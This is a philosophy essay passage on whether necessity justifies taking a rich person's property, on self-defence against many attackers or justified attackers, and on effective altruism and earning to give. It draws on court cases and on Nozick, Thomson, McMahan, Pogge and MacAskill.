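Account is the most important case, and it can't be excluded on the obvious ground that the employee needs this particular yacht, while any million dollars would do for the children. A starving man on a street with ten bakeries doesn't need any particular loaf, but that hardly deprives him of the right to take one. It would be odd if having more bread nearby weakened his right. The children's need is chronic, but that doesn't exclude the case either, since a child dying of malaria this week is in as much danger as the swimmer.

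Aquinas's remark about stewardship is more promising. When a fortune could save only a fraction of those who need it, somebody has to choose whom to help, and Aquinas leaves that choice to the owner. This would explain why people object to stealing to save one of three hundred villages, without accusing them of a fallacy. But Unger's billionaire hardly ever helps anyone, so he neglects the job that justified his position as steward. Mancilla might still reject the theft in Account, because the right she defends belongs to the needy themselves and she distinguishes it from forced assistance. Aquinas could not give that reason, because he allowed people to take property for a neighbour.

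### The dock and the bone marrow

Modern courts have allowed people to use others' property in an emergency and then made them pay for the damage. In November 1905 the steamship Reynolds had just finished unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a violent storm made it dangerous to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore out. The wind repeatedly threw the ship against the dock, causing $500 in damage. In Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co. (1910), the Supreme Court of Minnesota found that the crew had acted prudently but the shipowner must pay for the damage. The majority wrote that theologians allow a starving man to take food, but that he should pay for it when he can. Two judges dissented because they thought anyone who builds a dock accepts the risk of storms.

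A dock's owner may not turn away a ship in danger. In 1908 the Supreme Court of Vermont allowed a family to sue a man whose servant had untied their boat from his dock during a storm.

In McFall v. Shimp (1978), a Pittsburgh case, Robert McFall asked the court to order his cousin, David Shimp, to donate bone marrow. McFall was dying of aplastic anaemia, in which the marrow stops making enough blood cells, and Shimp was the only suitable donor his doctors had found. Judge John Flaherty called Shimp's refusal morally indefensible but would not compel him to donate, reasoning that forcing a person to submit to such an intrusion would upset the principles on which society rests. McFall died soon afterwards.

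The difference lies in the kind of thing at stake. As Quinn and Woollard argued, you have special authority over your body, and someone who enters it against your will overrides that authority however little he removes. The size of the loss does not explain the difference. Doctors take marrow from the hip bone with needles, usually under anaesthetic, and it grows back within weeks. Many people would much rather lose some marrow than pay for the damage to Unger's yacht. The chance of compensation does not explain the difference either, since McFall could have offered to pay for his cousin's time and pain.

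Some claims over wealth are still stronger than some claims over the body. If a single hair from a sleeping stranger would cure a dying child, few people would object to taking it. People would object far more to taking the stranger's savings. The two kinds of protection overlap in strength, but protection of the body starts higher and rises much more steeply as the intrusion becomes more serious.

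A person's duty to give marrow may also be as strong as their duty to give money, even if others are permitted to take only the money. Smith and Brogaard (2001), in *Living High and Letting Die*, an article named after Unger's book, start from Thomson's example in which you wake up attached to a sick violinist and must stay attached for nine months to keep him alive. Thomson thinks you may unplug yourself. Smith and Brogaard replace the machinery with a tiny radio taped to your stomach, and conclude that you must leave it on. If you must give money whenever this saves a life at small cost to yourself, they argue, you must accept small bodily burdens for the same reason. They extend this to pregnancy, on the assumption that a foetus is a human being, though many readers will reject their claim that its burdens are comparatively small. Like Judge Flaherty, they hold that a duty to give does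 not by itself permit a government to take.

### Owning yourself and owning a fortune

Libertarians who want to protect wealth as firmly as the body usually begin with self-ownership, the idea that each person owns himself as fully as anyone can own a thing. Nozick's argument in Anarchy, State and Utopia goes roughly as follows:

1. You own your body and your labour, so nobody may make you work for him without your consent.
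2. You may exchange your labour for whatever other people freely offer.
3. Whatever you get this way, from people who were entitled to it, is yours.
4. Someone who takes it from you has in effect made you work for his purposes for as long as it took you to earn it.
5. He is therefore acting as if he were a part-owner of you.

Nozick's example for the third step is the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. If a million fans who are entitled to their money each choose to pay 25 cents to watch him, he ends up with $250,000, and it is hard to see who could complain. On this argument, taxing earnings is "on a par with forced labor", and the accountant who robs the billionaire is close to enslaving him.

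A natural objection is that a person can avoid income tax by working less, whereas a slave can't choose to work less. Nozick replies by comparing a person who likes films with one who likes sunsets. The film lover has to work extra hours to buy a ticket, so the state taxes him to help the needy. The sunset lover gets his pleasure free and pays nothing. Nozick asks why it is right to make the film lover work for the needy if it would be wrong to make the sunset lover do so.

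The argument's third step is questionable because every fortune depends partly on land, oil, metals and other things that nobody made. Nozick accepts a limit, taken from Locke, on acquiring these. For example, nobody may appropriate the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. Many fortunes also come from inheritance or rising share prices, which makes it hard to say how many hours the thief has stolen.

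Even if we grant every step, we can calculate how much work the accountant has forced the man to do. If he earned one billion dollars at a steady rate over forty years, a million dollars is a thousandth of it, or about two weeks' work. Forcing a man to work for two weeks is ordinarily a serious wrong. But if a flood were about to drown 180 people, most of us would think that officials could order a healthy passer-by to fill sandbags for two weeks. Two weeks of forced work is a much smaller imposition than killing him or cutting off his foot.

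Self-ownership therefore supports a right to wealth but does not show that the right is strong. You own your nail file as well as your heart, so owning something does not by itself make your right to it a strong one. A libertarian who thinks the right to property is as strong as the right to life must say that Feinberg's backpacker, caught in a blizzard, may not break into a stranger's cabin to avoid freezing to death. Hardly any libertarian accepts this.

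### Property as a legal convention

Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel deny that the billionaire owned the whole sum in the first place. In The Myth of Ownership (2002), they argue that there is no market without government and no government without taxes. Courts enforce contracts, police protect warehouses, and laws create companies, patents and the right to inherit. A person's income before tax is therefore only an accounting figure within a system that includes taxation, not money he would have had if nobody had taxed him. On this view, we should ask whether the whole system, taxes included, is just, and a person owns whatever a just system leaves him. It makes no sense to ask whether a tax takes what is already his.

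The better argument for treating property differently from the body is that the law defines what property is as well as protecting it. You need the law to know what it means to own a share in a company or a patent that lasts twenty years, but not to know where your body ends. Needing the state's protection isn't enough to set property apart, because we also need police and courts to protect us from assault, and it does not follow that parliament decides who owns your kidneys.

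Defenders of natural property rights can reply that some property does not seem to depend on convention. If you clear a patch of unowned ground and grow vegetables, a stranger who eats them all while you sleep has wronged you, even if there is no state. This is plausible, but it supports a claim to a small holding much better than a claim to a billionaire's portfolio, because the kinds of wealth that make people very rich depend most on convention.

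But Murphy and Nagel's argument does little to justify the accountant. A convention can give people genuine claims, just as the rules of chess give you a right to your turn. The law may set the tax as high as justice allows, but until it does so the billionaire's money is his and the accountant breaks the rules by taking it. To justify him, one would also have to argue that the rules are so unjust that they no longer bind anyone who could save a child by breaking them. The children have a good case for this claim. They live elsewhere, so the legislature that defines the billionaire's property does not answer to them. They had no part in making its rules, get little from them, and may die because of them.

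### Stealing from Bill Gates

Even libertarians who agree that property is a natural right disagree about when it may be overridden. In July 2021 the economists Bryan Caplan and David Henderson, who shared a blog on Econlib, argued about a case in which John's daughter is dying of cancer. John can pay for treatment that has a reasonably good chance of saving her only by hacking into Bill Gates's bank account. Caplan thought John may do it, because we must respect libertarian rights unless the consequences are very bad. Otherwise, he wrote, you may not steal a dime to save the world.

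Henderson agreed about the dime but not about John. He argued that if John may steal, so may the 100 million poorest people in India, who could each hold off starvation for a year or two with $1,000. Together they would take $100 billion, enough to wipe out Gates's fortune. Caplan answered that hardly any of them could steal from Gates, so permitting it would do no damage. If they all could, and society would suffer as a result, he would go back to condemning theft.

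Henderson found it bizarre that a right to steal should depend on computer skills. Somebody clever enough to rob Gates's account could presumably earn the money, so theft would not be a last resort. He also asked whether the thefts would become wrong once Gates had lost a million dollars, a hundred million or a billion. He thought Caplan had counted only one consequence and overlooked that people who come to believe John did right will find many other thefts acceptable too. One reader objected that the permission is irrelevant if almost nobody can use it and false if many people can.

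The dilemma is too hasty. A hiker caught in a blizzard may break into a cabin, and that permission still matters even though it would be disastrous if everyone broke into cabins. Blizzards are rare and hikers are few, so the permission is seldom used. Extreme poverty is common, and every argument for robbing Gates to save one child applies equally to the next, so something outside the individual case has to limit the total. Caplan sets that limit by looking at the consequences, but an individual thief cannot know how many others are stealing at the same time.

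Another reader, whom Henderson quotes with approval, compared John to the hiker and said that John must repay Gates and cover any extra costs. That would turn the theft into a forced loan, which is much easier to defend. But the accountant in Account can't repay the million, and if restitution were a condition of taking, only people with good prospects would be allowed to save their children this way. The better view is that a person who takes out of necessity owes what he can pay. Thomson's rule about sharing the cost suggests that those he saves, and everyone else who ought to have helped, may owe something too.

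Using Gates as the victim also complicates the example, because his foundation spends billions on vaccines and fighting malaria. If John takes $100,000 that would otherwise have gone to the charities GiveWell recommends, saving his daughter may lead to about eighteen other deaths. Unger avoided this problem by supposing that his billionaire chooses charities badly.

### The thief and the tax collector

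If every poor parent has the same reason to take a little from the rich, a tax is the sensible way to arrange it. A tax takes wealth for the same purpose as the accountant does, which seems a reason to judge the two alike. Nozick thinks the tax and the theft are equally wrong, while a utilitarian who ignored side effects would call them equally right. Most people accept the tax and condemn the theft, for reasons that don't depend on how much the billionaire loses.

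A tax follows a public rule. The billionaire knows in advance what he will owe, other billionaires owe the same, and he can vote or go to court if he thinks the tax is unfair. The accountant picks one victim, decides on his own how much the victim can spare, and chooses where the money goes. He may choose well, but the next accountant may favor a different cause and feel just as certain. People who disagree deeply about what is worth paying for need a way of deciding that does not depend on who has access to the money.

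Martha Nussbaum made a related complaint in the London Review of Books that Unger had no interest in institutions. She objected that if everyone followed his advice and gave away most of their wealth, Oxfam and UNICEF would run much of the world without answering to voters. Unger replied that he was addressing individual readers in the world as it is, where almost nobody gives much, and not proposing a programme for everybody. This is a fair defence of giving, because his readers have authority over their own money, but a weaker defence of stealing. Nussbaum reports that by the end of the book he thinks we must sometimes steal to relieve misery, and that philosophers should perhaps keep quiet about it in public. A rule that works only if other people don't hear of it is a poor basis for deciding when one person may take another's money.

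Whether the billionaire ought to give, whether the state may tax him, and whether a private person may take his money are therefore separate questions. As Smith and Brogaard point out, someone can think he ought to give without thinking that the state may tax him. Most supporters of welfare states think the state may tax him without thinking that a private person may take his money. One could even hold the reverse, that desperate people may take his money but that officials who are in no danger may not take it for them.

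Taxes also affect when necessity justifies taking another person's property. A person who steals bread can rarely claim that he had no other choice if the state already feeds the hungry. The needy have the strongest claim to take when no state helps them, and children who die of malaria are usually in that position. The governments that could tax billionaires on their behalf spend only a small part of their revenue on these children.

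Harris's survival lottery has the features that make taxes more acceptable than theft: a public rule, equal treatment, and a purpose everyone can understand. Most people accept losing a third of their income on those terms, but few would accept losing their organs. Conscription is a large exception, though a conscript has a weapon and a chance of coming home, and a person chosen by the lottery would have neither.

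## Self-defence when one is outnumbered

Suppose the survival lottery picks someone who has a weapon. Harris thought the most promising objection to his scheme was that this person may defend himself, and most people would agree that the young man in Transplant may at least struggle. It is less clear how much harm he may do, and to whom, when five people will die if he succeeds.

### Five attackers and one victim

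Five men corner an innocent woman to murder her, and she can save herself only by killing all of them. Almost everyone except strict pacifists thinks she may, although five people will then die instead of one. A utilitarian can partly explain this, since murderers often kill again and armed victims deter others. But few people would tell her to submit even if these men would never hurt anyone else and nobody would ever learn what had happened.

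Treating murder as especially bad does not fully explain the verdict either. Suppose again that each murder is as bad as k extra deaths. If she submits, there is one death and one murder, for a total of 1 + k. If she shoots n attackers, there are n deaths and no murders, for a total of n. On this view, she may shoot only if n is less than 1 + k. If k is 50, she may defend herself against a gang of 50 but must submit to a gang of 52, so a gang could make it wrong for her to defend herself by recruiting more members.

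Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, offers an explanation that does not compare totals. You are standing in a meadow when a man who hates you drives a truck at you. You can't outrun it, but you happen to have an anti-tank gun. Her reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. You have a right that the driver not kill you.
2. He will violate that right unless you kill him.
3. So, in these circumstances, he has no right that you not kill him.
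4. So you may kill him.

Philosophers say that such a driver is liable to defensive harm, meaning that the harm does not wrong him. But the workman on the side track keeps his right not to be killed, and only a much greater good can override it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) explains. Justifying his death by appeal to such a good is called a lesser-evil justification.

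None of the attackers has a right that the woman not kill him, so a sixth attacker gives the first five no extra protection. Kamm holds that we should compare the victim's loss with each attacker's separately, and that if every comparison favours the victim, she may kill them all. Many philosophers find it hard to accept that she may kill any number of attackers, especially if they are partly excused. Some suggest that the deaths of liable people remain bad, and that enough of them could outweigh the victim's justification. The total number of deaths would then matter, though presumably only when it is well above five.

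Philosophers also disagree about what makes a person liable. Thomson thinks a person can be liable without being at fault or even acting. She thinks you may blow up the truck even if a villain has drugged the driver into temporary insanity. If someone pushes a fat man off a cliff above your deck and he will crush you, she thinks you may move your awning so that he falls past you to the road. Critics reply that on this reasoning a falling stone would violate your rights. McMahan requires moral responsibility. On his view, a careful driver whose car goes out of control is liable because she chose a risky activity, but the falling man is not. A stricter account requires blame, so the careful driver would not be liable either.

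Even a villain is liable only to harm that is necessary and proportionate. Killing the truck driver is unnecessary if you could stop him by pointing the gun and shouting. Killing someone to prevent a slap, or to stop a thief from taking your wallet or hat, is disproportionate. Harming bystanders is much harder to justify than harming an attacker. McMahan holds in *Self-Defense Against Justified Threateners* that you may not throw a grenade at your attacker if it would also kill two innocent people nearby.

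### The surgeon and her patients

If the young man in Transplant can't escape or disarm the surgeon, he may kill her. For Thomson, it doesn't matter whether she acts from hatred or from concern for her patients, because an attacker's fault is irrelevant when you must kill her to save your own life. The surgeon is also responsible in McMahan's sense, because she knows what she is doing. If she sincerely believes that she ought to operate, only someone who thinks that liability requires blame might doubt that the young man may kill her.

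The anaesthetist and the orderly who straps the victim down are probably liable as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an archer attacking a woman with the aid of two helpers, who make the arrows and dip them in poison. If she could save herself only by shooting one of the helpers, it is hard to believe that doing so would be wrong merely because someone else fires the arrows.

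If the young man kills the surgeon, the five patients will die too. McMahan discusses a similar case, in which a murderer who is about to kill you is also a surgeon due to perform two life-saving operations tomorrow that nobody else can do. McMahan thinks you may kill him, although you may not kill two bystanders with the grenade, because deaths you cause by preventing a rescue count for less than deaths you cause by killing. The young man has an even stronger justification, since the only rescue he prevents is one that would kill him.

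Thomson adds that the attacker may not fight back. If the young man grabs a scalpel and the surgeon kills him, she can't plead self-defence, because she had already lost her right not to be killed by him. Harris's dying patients, Y and Z, might plead that they are defending their own lives against A, who will outlive them unless somebody kills him. But A is not attacking them. Thomson imagines villains who starve you in a dungeon and then put a baby in with you. You will die unless you eat the baby, but this doesn't make the baby a threat. She calls such people bystanders, and thinks you may not kill one to save yourself when only your two lives are at stake.

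By the same reasoning, the young man may not kill the five waiting patients to save himself. Suppose the surgeon is behind thick glass, preparing to release a gas that will kill him, and he can reach only the machines keeping the patients alive. Switching them off would kill the patients and leave her no reason to kill him. The patients are asleep and know nothing of her plan. Their need gives her a motive, but they will not kill him, so he may not kill them. This is true even though he would only be removing them and not using them. In another of Thomson's cases, you are running from a gunman and can escape only across a bridge that will hold one person. Someone is already on it, and you may not topple him off.

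However, a patient who is lying still is not always a bystander. If the patients had paid the surgeon to kill the young man, they would be like people who hire a hit man, and most of us think such people are liable. A patient who agreed to the plan and was then sedated is a harder case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a bank robber, Bob, who is supposed to keep watch but falls asleep. The other robbers threaten to kill a witness, and a passer-by can save her only by shooting Bob, which would scare them away. Bob has contributed nothing to the threat, but the philosopher Saba Bazargan argues that he is liable because he joined the robbery intending to do his part. This argument does not apply to a patient who merely hopes for a heart, because that patient has not joined any plan.

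So the young man may kill a whole surgical team but not one uninvolved patient. His right of self-defence holds however many people attack him, but it does not entitle him to shift the danger he faces onto others.

### Resisting someone who is right to kill you

The surgeon is an easy case because most people think she acts wrongly. But most people think a passer-by may turn a trolley away from five people and towards one workman. Suppose the workman can stop the passer-by by jamming the switch or, in another version, only by throwing a grenade that will kill the passer-by. In either case, the trolley will then kill the five.

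McMahan imagines a war in which five airmen are about to bomb a military target. The bombing is the only way to save 100 innocent civilians from murder, and he stipulates that it is justified. But the explosion will also throw debris across the border of a neutral country and kill all five inhabitants of a village. The villagers have an anti-aircraft gun. Most people to whom McMahan has described the case think the villagers may shoot down the plane. He once defended this view but has changed his mind.

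His main argument is that if the airmen were liable, neutral strangers could kill them to protect the villagers, and the airmen would have no right to defend themselves, although they are risking their lives to do something admirable. Even the enemy soldiers threatening the civilians would seem to be justified in shooting the plane down. McMahan finds this very hard to believe, since those soldiers are the reason the airmen have to drop the bomb.

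Another view is that the airmen are not liable, but the villagers have a special permission, which strangers do not share, to put their own lives first. The philosopher Jonathan Quong defends permissions of this kind. McMahan objects that they allow too much. If the villagers may kill five people who have not forfeited their rights, it is hard to see why you may not shake an innocent person off a narrow bridge to escape a murderer. Defenders have proposed further principles to protect bystanders, but philosophers still disagree about whether these succeed.

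McMahan thinks that the villagers may jam the plane's bomb doors, which would hurt nobody directly, even though the 100 civilians would then die. The villagers have no duty to sacrifice themselves for the civilians, so they may refuse to let others sacrifice them. For the same reason, the workman may jam the switch. A stranger may not do it for him, because a stranger has no comparable reason to prefer one life to five. But McMahan thinks that if the number of civilians were large enough, the villagers would not be allowed to jam the doors.

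Uwe Steinhoff thinks this gives the villagers too little. In *The Liability of Justified Attackers*, he argues that McMahan can't consistently say that the airmen infringe the villagers' rights while denying that the villagers may defend themselves. He has also pointed out that injured villagers could demand compensation from the airmen, but injured airmen couldn't demand it from the villagers, which suggests that only the villagers would be wronged.

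McMahan answers with the case of a passer-by who breaks into an empty house and takes some insulin to save a diabetic in a coma. Even if she owes the owner compensation, he would not have been permitted to use harmful force to stop her had he been at home. This shows that a person can have a right without being permitted to defend it violently. But the villagers have a much stronger case for resisting than the owner, because they would lose their lives and have no duty to give them up. The owner would lose only some insulin, which McMahan thinks he would have had a duty to give up.

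Helen Frowe allows the workman even less self-defence than McMahan does. She argues in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming* that a person who can rescue others without great sacrifice, and without violating anyone's rights, ordinarily has a duty to do so, even if this means harming an innocent person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she concludes that the passer-by must turn the trolley, and that morality can't require him to do this while also permitting the workman to stop him, so the workman may not even jam the switch. Her argument doesn't apply if turning the trolley is optional, as most philosophers who have considered the matter think. Anyone who accepts Thomson's later view, that the passer-by may not turn the trolley at all, can treat him as an ordinary wrongful attacker.

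Suppose that threshold deontology is true, that killing one person is justified whenever it saves more than 50, and that the poisoner in Bequest is certain to save 180 children. If McMahan is right, the widow may pour her drink away, but she may not shoot the poisoner, even if she will otherwise die. A waiter who notices the poison may not warn her, since he has no special reason to prefer her life to the children's. These results seem at least as hard to accept as the claim that the poisoning is justified, so threshold deontologists have a reason to set the threshold much higher than 50.

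There is much less doubt that other people may intervene when the killing is wrong. Thomson holds that if you may kill an attacker, a third party may normally kill him for you, because the attacker has no right to life that people in a position to stop him must respect. A nurse may therefore shoot the surgeon to save the young man. Thomson thinks she may also do nothing, while others think she has a duty to help if she can do so safely. If she can stop the surgeon by locking the operating theatre, she must do that instead.

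### Defending money and shelter

An owner may use some force against an ordinary thief, but only a little if the thief threatens only property, as Thomson's remark about the wallet shows. If the taker is saving a life, the owner may do even less. According to McMahan, an owner whose loss would be so great that he has no duty to accept it may thwart the rescuer, but not by seriously harming her. On this view, the billionaire in Unger's Yacht may not shoot the employee who takes his boat to reach a drowning woman. He might be allowed to hide the key if the damage would be more than he has a duty to bear, though it would be a terrible thing to do.

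The Vermont case about the boat and the dock supports a stronger restriction on owners. On 13 November 1904, Sylvester Ploof was sailing on Lake Champlain with his wife and two children when a violent storm began. He moored his sloop at a dock on Henry Putnam's island, and Putnam's servant untied the boat. The storm drove it ashore and destroyed it, throwing the family into the water and onto the shore and injuring them.

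Putnam argued that Ploof had not shown that he couldn't have moored safely to some natural object instead. The Supreme Court of Vermont answered in *Sylvester A. Ploof v. Henry W. Putnam* (1908) that this was a question for the trial, and it let the claim proceed. The judges wrote that the doctrine of necessity applies "with special force to the preservation of human life". They cited an old English case in which a passenger threw another man's casket overboard to keep a barge with 47 passengers afloat in a storm, and the court held that he had acted lawfully. A jury later found for Ploof, and the Vermont court upheld the judgment in *Sylvester A. Ploof v. Henry Putnam* (1910).

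The servant only untied the boat from his employer's dock, which is about the mildest way to remove an intruder. He did not hit anyone or damage the boat himself. On Woollard's account, a person who withdraws his own property from someone in need often merely allows harm. The judges nevertheless held that the family could recover damages, so in effect the dock was not Putnam's to withdraw while the storm lasted. The ruling is weak support for an accountant who permanently takes a million dollars, because it concerned one family in immediate danger who needed a dock for a few hours.

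McMahan's own view about bank accounts is closer to ordinary opinion. Suppose you have a duty to give a large sum to a charity but are away climbing mountains. He thinks the charity may not take the money from your account, even though a passer-by may take the insulin, but he admits he is not sure what the difference is. If he is right, the billionaire in Account may have guards remove the accountant from his desk, though they may not shoot him.

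### When the rich are the attackers

All of this assumes that the rich person did nothing to put the needy in danger. The German philosopher Thomas Pogge denies it. In World Poverty and Human Rights (2002), he appeals to the duty not to harm, which even libertarians accept, and argues that most people in rich countries are breaking it:

1. The governments of rich countries, acting for their citizens, largely shape the rules of the world economy.
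2. These rules foreseeably keep huge numbers of people in life-threatening poverty.
3. Other feasible rules would leave far fewer people in such poverty.
4. People who impose such rules on others are harming them, as well as failing to help.

One of Pogge's examples is that whoever seizes power in a country can sell its oil and borrow in its name. Foreign companies and banks treat these deals as valid, which rewards coups and leaves the population with the debts. If Pogge is right, a child dying of a disease of poverty can appeal to a right of defence as well as ask for aid, and the billionaire is less of a bystander than he appears.

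Cécile Fabre goes further in Cosmopolitan War (2012), arguing that very poor people may in principle have a just cause for war against affluent people who fail in their duties to them. She does not need Pogge's claim about harm, because she thinks that failing to help can be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Sally, who could easily pull Jimmy out of a river but doesn't want to get her shoes wet. Jimmy can save himself by knocking her in with a rock and climbing out over her, but she will lose a finger to piranhas. Sally had no duty to give up a finger to rescue him. But Fabre and several others think that, because she refused to help when it would only have wet her shoes, she is now liable to bear a greater burden. Critics reply that Jimmy may impose only the burden she originally had a duty to bear.

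Pogge's claim about harm is the most disputed part of the argument. The philosopher Mathias Risse has objected that life expectancy and income have risen enormously under the present global order, including in poor countries, so it is unclear that the order has harmed the poor. Pogge can reply that the order should be compared with a fairer set of rules, not with the past, because an order that harms the poor less each year still harms them. Critics also point out that some countries have escaped poverty under the same global rules while others have not, which suggests that domestic governments matter more. Pogge answers that pupils with the same teacher also do differently, but the teacher can still be the reason that the whole class does badly.

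Even if the rules do harm the poor, each citizen's part in them is tiny. Fabre herself has argued that most civilians contribute too little to an unjust war to be liable to killing. But people who contribute very little may still be liable. In one example, a man holds his victim down in a bathtub and offers $20 to anyone who will help to drown him. One hundred and ten people each pour in a litre of water, when 100 litres are enough. No single litre makes a difference, but it seems that the victim may kill one of the helpers if he must. These helpers know that they are taking part in a murder, however, while most voters and shoppers do not intend to kill anyone and may sincerely doubt Pogge's economic claims. On accounts of liability that require responsibility or blame, voters and shoppers should therefore be liable to less harm than the helpers, if they are liable at all.

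Force must also be necessary to save lives, and shooting a banker does not feed anyone. A war by the very poor against rich countries would probably fail and kill many bystanders, including poor ones. Even if Fabre is right about what would justify a war in principle, the usual requirements of proportionality and a reasonable chance of success could still rule out almost every actual war. Taking money avoids much of this difficulty, because the money itself would save lives.

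The argument therefore supports the thief in Account more strongly than the poisoner in Bequest. The poisoner would have to show that the widow's tiny share in an unjust system makes her liable to death, which very few people would believe. The thief has to show only that the billionaire is liable to lose a thousandth of his fortune. If he is, the thief could claim to be defending the children, and the billionaire would have no right to use force to stop him. But we can't tell from Pogge's argument how much any particular rich person owes, and a billionaire who campaigned for fairer trade rules might owe much less than one who lobbied against them.

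## Earning to give, harmful jobs and fraud

A person can lawfully move money from rich countries to children who would otherwise die of malaria by earning it and giving it away. Effective altruism, a movement that began in Oxford in about 2010, encourages this, and some of its members have chosen careers in finance to give more. They defend the choice by pointing to the number of lives their donations save. Critics answer that someone who reasons this way has no good reason not to take other people's money too.

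### Singer's pond

The movement owes a great deal to Peter Singer's 1972 article Famine, Affluence, and Morality. Its argument, which Pummer sets out in *Risky Giving*, goes roughly like this:

1. People in extreme poverty suffer and die for lack of food, shelter and medical care, and this is very bad.
2. If you can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything nearly as morally significant, it is wrong not to.
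3. By giving to effective charities, you can prevent some of this suffering and death without sacrificing anything nearly as morally significant.
4. So it is wrong not to give.

Singer supports the second premise with an example. You walk past a shallow pond where a child is drowning, and you can save the child, but you will ruin your clothes and shoes. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be wrong to walk on, and the premise explains why. Singer is a consequentialist, but people who hold other moral theories can accept the premise too.

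Singer deliberately left it vague what counts as "nearly as morally significant". Pummer, a philosopher at St Andrews, points out that someone who believes in options can therefore say that reducing yourself to poverty is significant enough to count. Someone who believes in constraints can say the same about stealing, so for that person the argument doesn't imply a duty to rob the rich and give the money to charity.

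It doesn't imply that the robbery is wrong either, because the second premise is only about when it is wrong not to help. But for a consequentialist who thinks that stealing matters only for its effects, the premise does imply that the employee in Unger's Account should move the billionaire's money, provided that everything goes as smoothly as Unger stipulates.

### The case for a well-paid job

Singer asks what you should do with your income, and Brian Tomasik, an American who writes about reducing suffering, asked whether you should choose your job for its income. At school he had belonged to a club that sold pizza to raise money against hunger. A sale took the members at least five to seven hours in total and brought in about $150. A friend's father probably earned about $100 an hour, and Tomasik wondered why they didn't just ask the father to donate an hour and a half's pay.

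*Why Activists Should Consider Making Lots of Money* (Tomasik, 2006) adds a second consideration. Alice and ten other people apply to run campaigns for an advocacy group. Alice gets the job and feels good about everything she achieves, but somebody else would have achieved most of it. Replaceability is the degree to which the next candidate would have done the same work. The entry on replaceability on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, gives an example from Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations has not increased the number of lives saved by 100 if another surgeon would have taken her job.

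The philosopher William MacAskill, another founder of 80,000 Hours, turned these ideas into an academic argument in *Against the common-sense view of ethical careers* (2011) and *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference* (2014). We can put it as follows:

1. You have a strong moral reason to choose the career that makes the most difference.
2. In a well-paid job you can often donate enough to pay for several charity workers.
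3. If you take a charity job, you displace someone who would have done nearly as much good. If you take a job in a bank, you displace someone who would probably have donated very little.
4. You can send donations to whichever charity does the most good and change your mind when you learn more, while a charity worker can help only the charity that employs her.
5. So a harmless, well-paid job is often ethically better than a job in a charity.

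MacAskill calls this kind of conclusion the Weak Claim, because it covers only morally innocuous careers. He admits that the 2014 argument is consequentialist in flavour but thinks every moral theory should count making a difference as one important consideration. By GiveWell's estimates of the cost of saving a life, a banker who gives away $50,000 a year saves roughly 9 to 14 lives a year, and few charity workers can be confident of doing as well. 80,000 Hours originally called this career "professional philanthropy". In 2012 a supporter complained that the name was confusing, and Tomasik suggested "earning to give".

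The third premise needs some correction, because replaceability reduces the value of donations as well as the value of charity jobs. Tomasik imagines that a charity hires Bob as a researcher with your $40,000. Bob does 1.3 units of good there, but he would otherwise have done 1 unit at another charity. That charity replaces him with Chris, who does 0.6 units and would otherwise have done none. Your donation therefore adds 1.3 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.9 units, less than the 1.3 units Bob does.

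By 2015 the movement had become more cautious about earning to give. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) called replaceability a "relatively weak argument" for it. The paper gave better reasons, including that some people are unusually good at making money and that donors can move their money to the most urgent cause. That year MacAskill said that only a small proportion of people should earn to give over the long term, partly because the movement's organisations needed skilled staff more than money. Tomasik worked on Microsoft's search engine for four years and then left to do research on how to do good.

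### Why stop at your own money?

Suppose Mia manages rich people's investments and gives half her salary to malaria charities. She tells a colleague that his new car isn't worth the lives of ten children. He asks why their clients' cars are worth more. Mia could save about 180 children by quietly moving a million dollars out of a client's account. If she says the money belongs to the client, he will answer that his salary belongs to him. Dan Moller made much the same complaint about utilitarians.

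Mia has a good answer if she isn't a utilitarian. Her colleague owns his salary, so she may not take it, but that doesn't show that he is right to spend it on a car. She can therefore tell him he ought to give and still refuse to take anything from him or the clients.

Effective altruists often define their project in a way that allows this answer. The movement's own introduction describes effective altruism as an attempt to find out how to help others most and then to do it. Chappell, in *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (2023), points out that this project doesn't require anyone to devote their whole life to it or to reject constraints on harming people. He describes the underlying philosophy as "utilitarianism minus the controversial bits". In 2019 MacAskill proposed a more technical definition, on which effective altruists use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most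 good with a given amount of resources, and then do it. Because this definition takes the resources as given, it doesn't support stealing more.

In *Whether and Where to Give*, Pummer describes "consequentialism-plus-constraints", the view that you must do the most good you can without violating a constraint. He thinks this demands too much and that we also have options not to do the most good. But he argues that these options don't let you ignore numbers. Suppose one runaway train is heading toward one person and another toward a hundred, and you can stop one of the trains by giving up your arm. You may refuse, because losing an arm is a large sacrifice, but if you do give it up, it seems wrong to save the one instead of the hundred. Similarly, you may be free to keep your money but wrong to give it to a much less effective charity. Pummer assumes that the charities he discusses infringe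 nobody's rights.

These definitions show that an effective altruist can consistently condemn theft. They don't help utilitarians, including many of the movement's leading thinkers, because for a utilitarian a constraint is only a useful rule. They also leave open how strong the constraint is. If a right over money can be overridden to save 50 lives, then even an effective altruist who believes in constraints may rob a billionaire of $275,000 to do so.

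### Does giving take anything from anyone?

The other reply is that earning takes nothing that belongs to other people. Mia's clients agree to pay her, so when she gives her salary away, she hasn't used anyone or infringed anyone's rights. This seems right about most jobs, though the donor might still harm people in two ways.

The first way a donor may harm people is through the charity. The philosopher Leif Wenar, whom Pummer quotes, warned in 2010 that aid can strengthen corrupt officials and warlords, raise prices, or draw people away from work that supported them. Even a project that helps overall may leave some people worse off than if the donor had done nothing. A donor to a bad project may therefore actively harm people, whereas someone who walks past the pond lets a child drown.

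Pummer answers with two cases. In the first, 100 people have an illness that only 20 per cent of them will survive. A drug in the water supply would raise each person's chance of survival to 90 per cent, but it also damages the liver, which reduces that chance to 80 per cent. In the second, a different drug would raise the chance to 90 per cent without harming the ill, but 100 healthy people would also drink the water, and each would have a 10 per cent chance of dying from it. On average, the first drug saves 60 more people, while the second saves 70 more of the ill and kills 10 of the healthy, again a net gain of 60. A utilitarian has no reason to prefer either. But the second is harder to justify, because the people it puts at risk are not the ones who stand to gain, as they are in the first.

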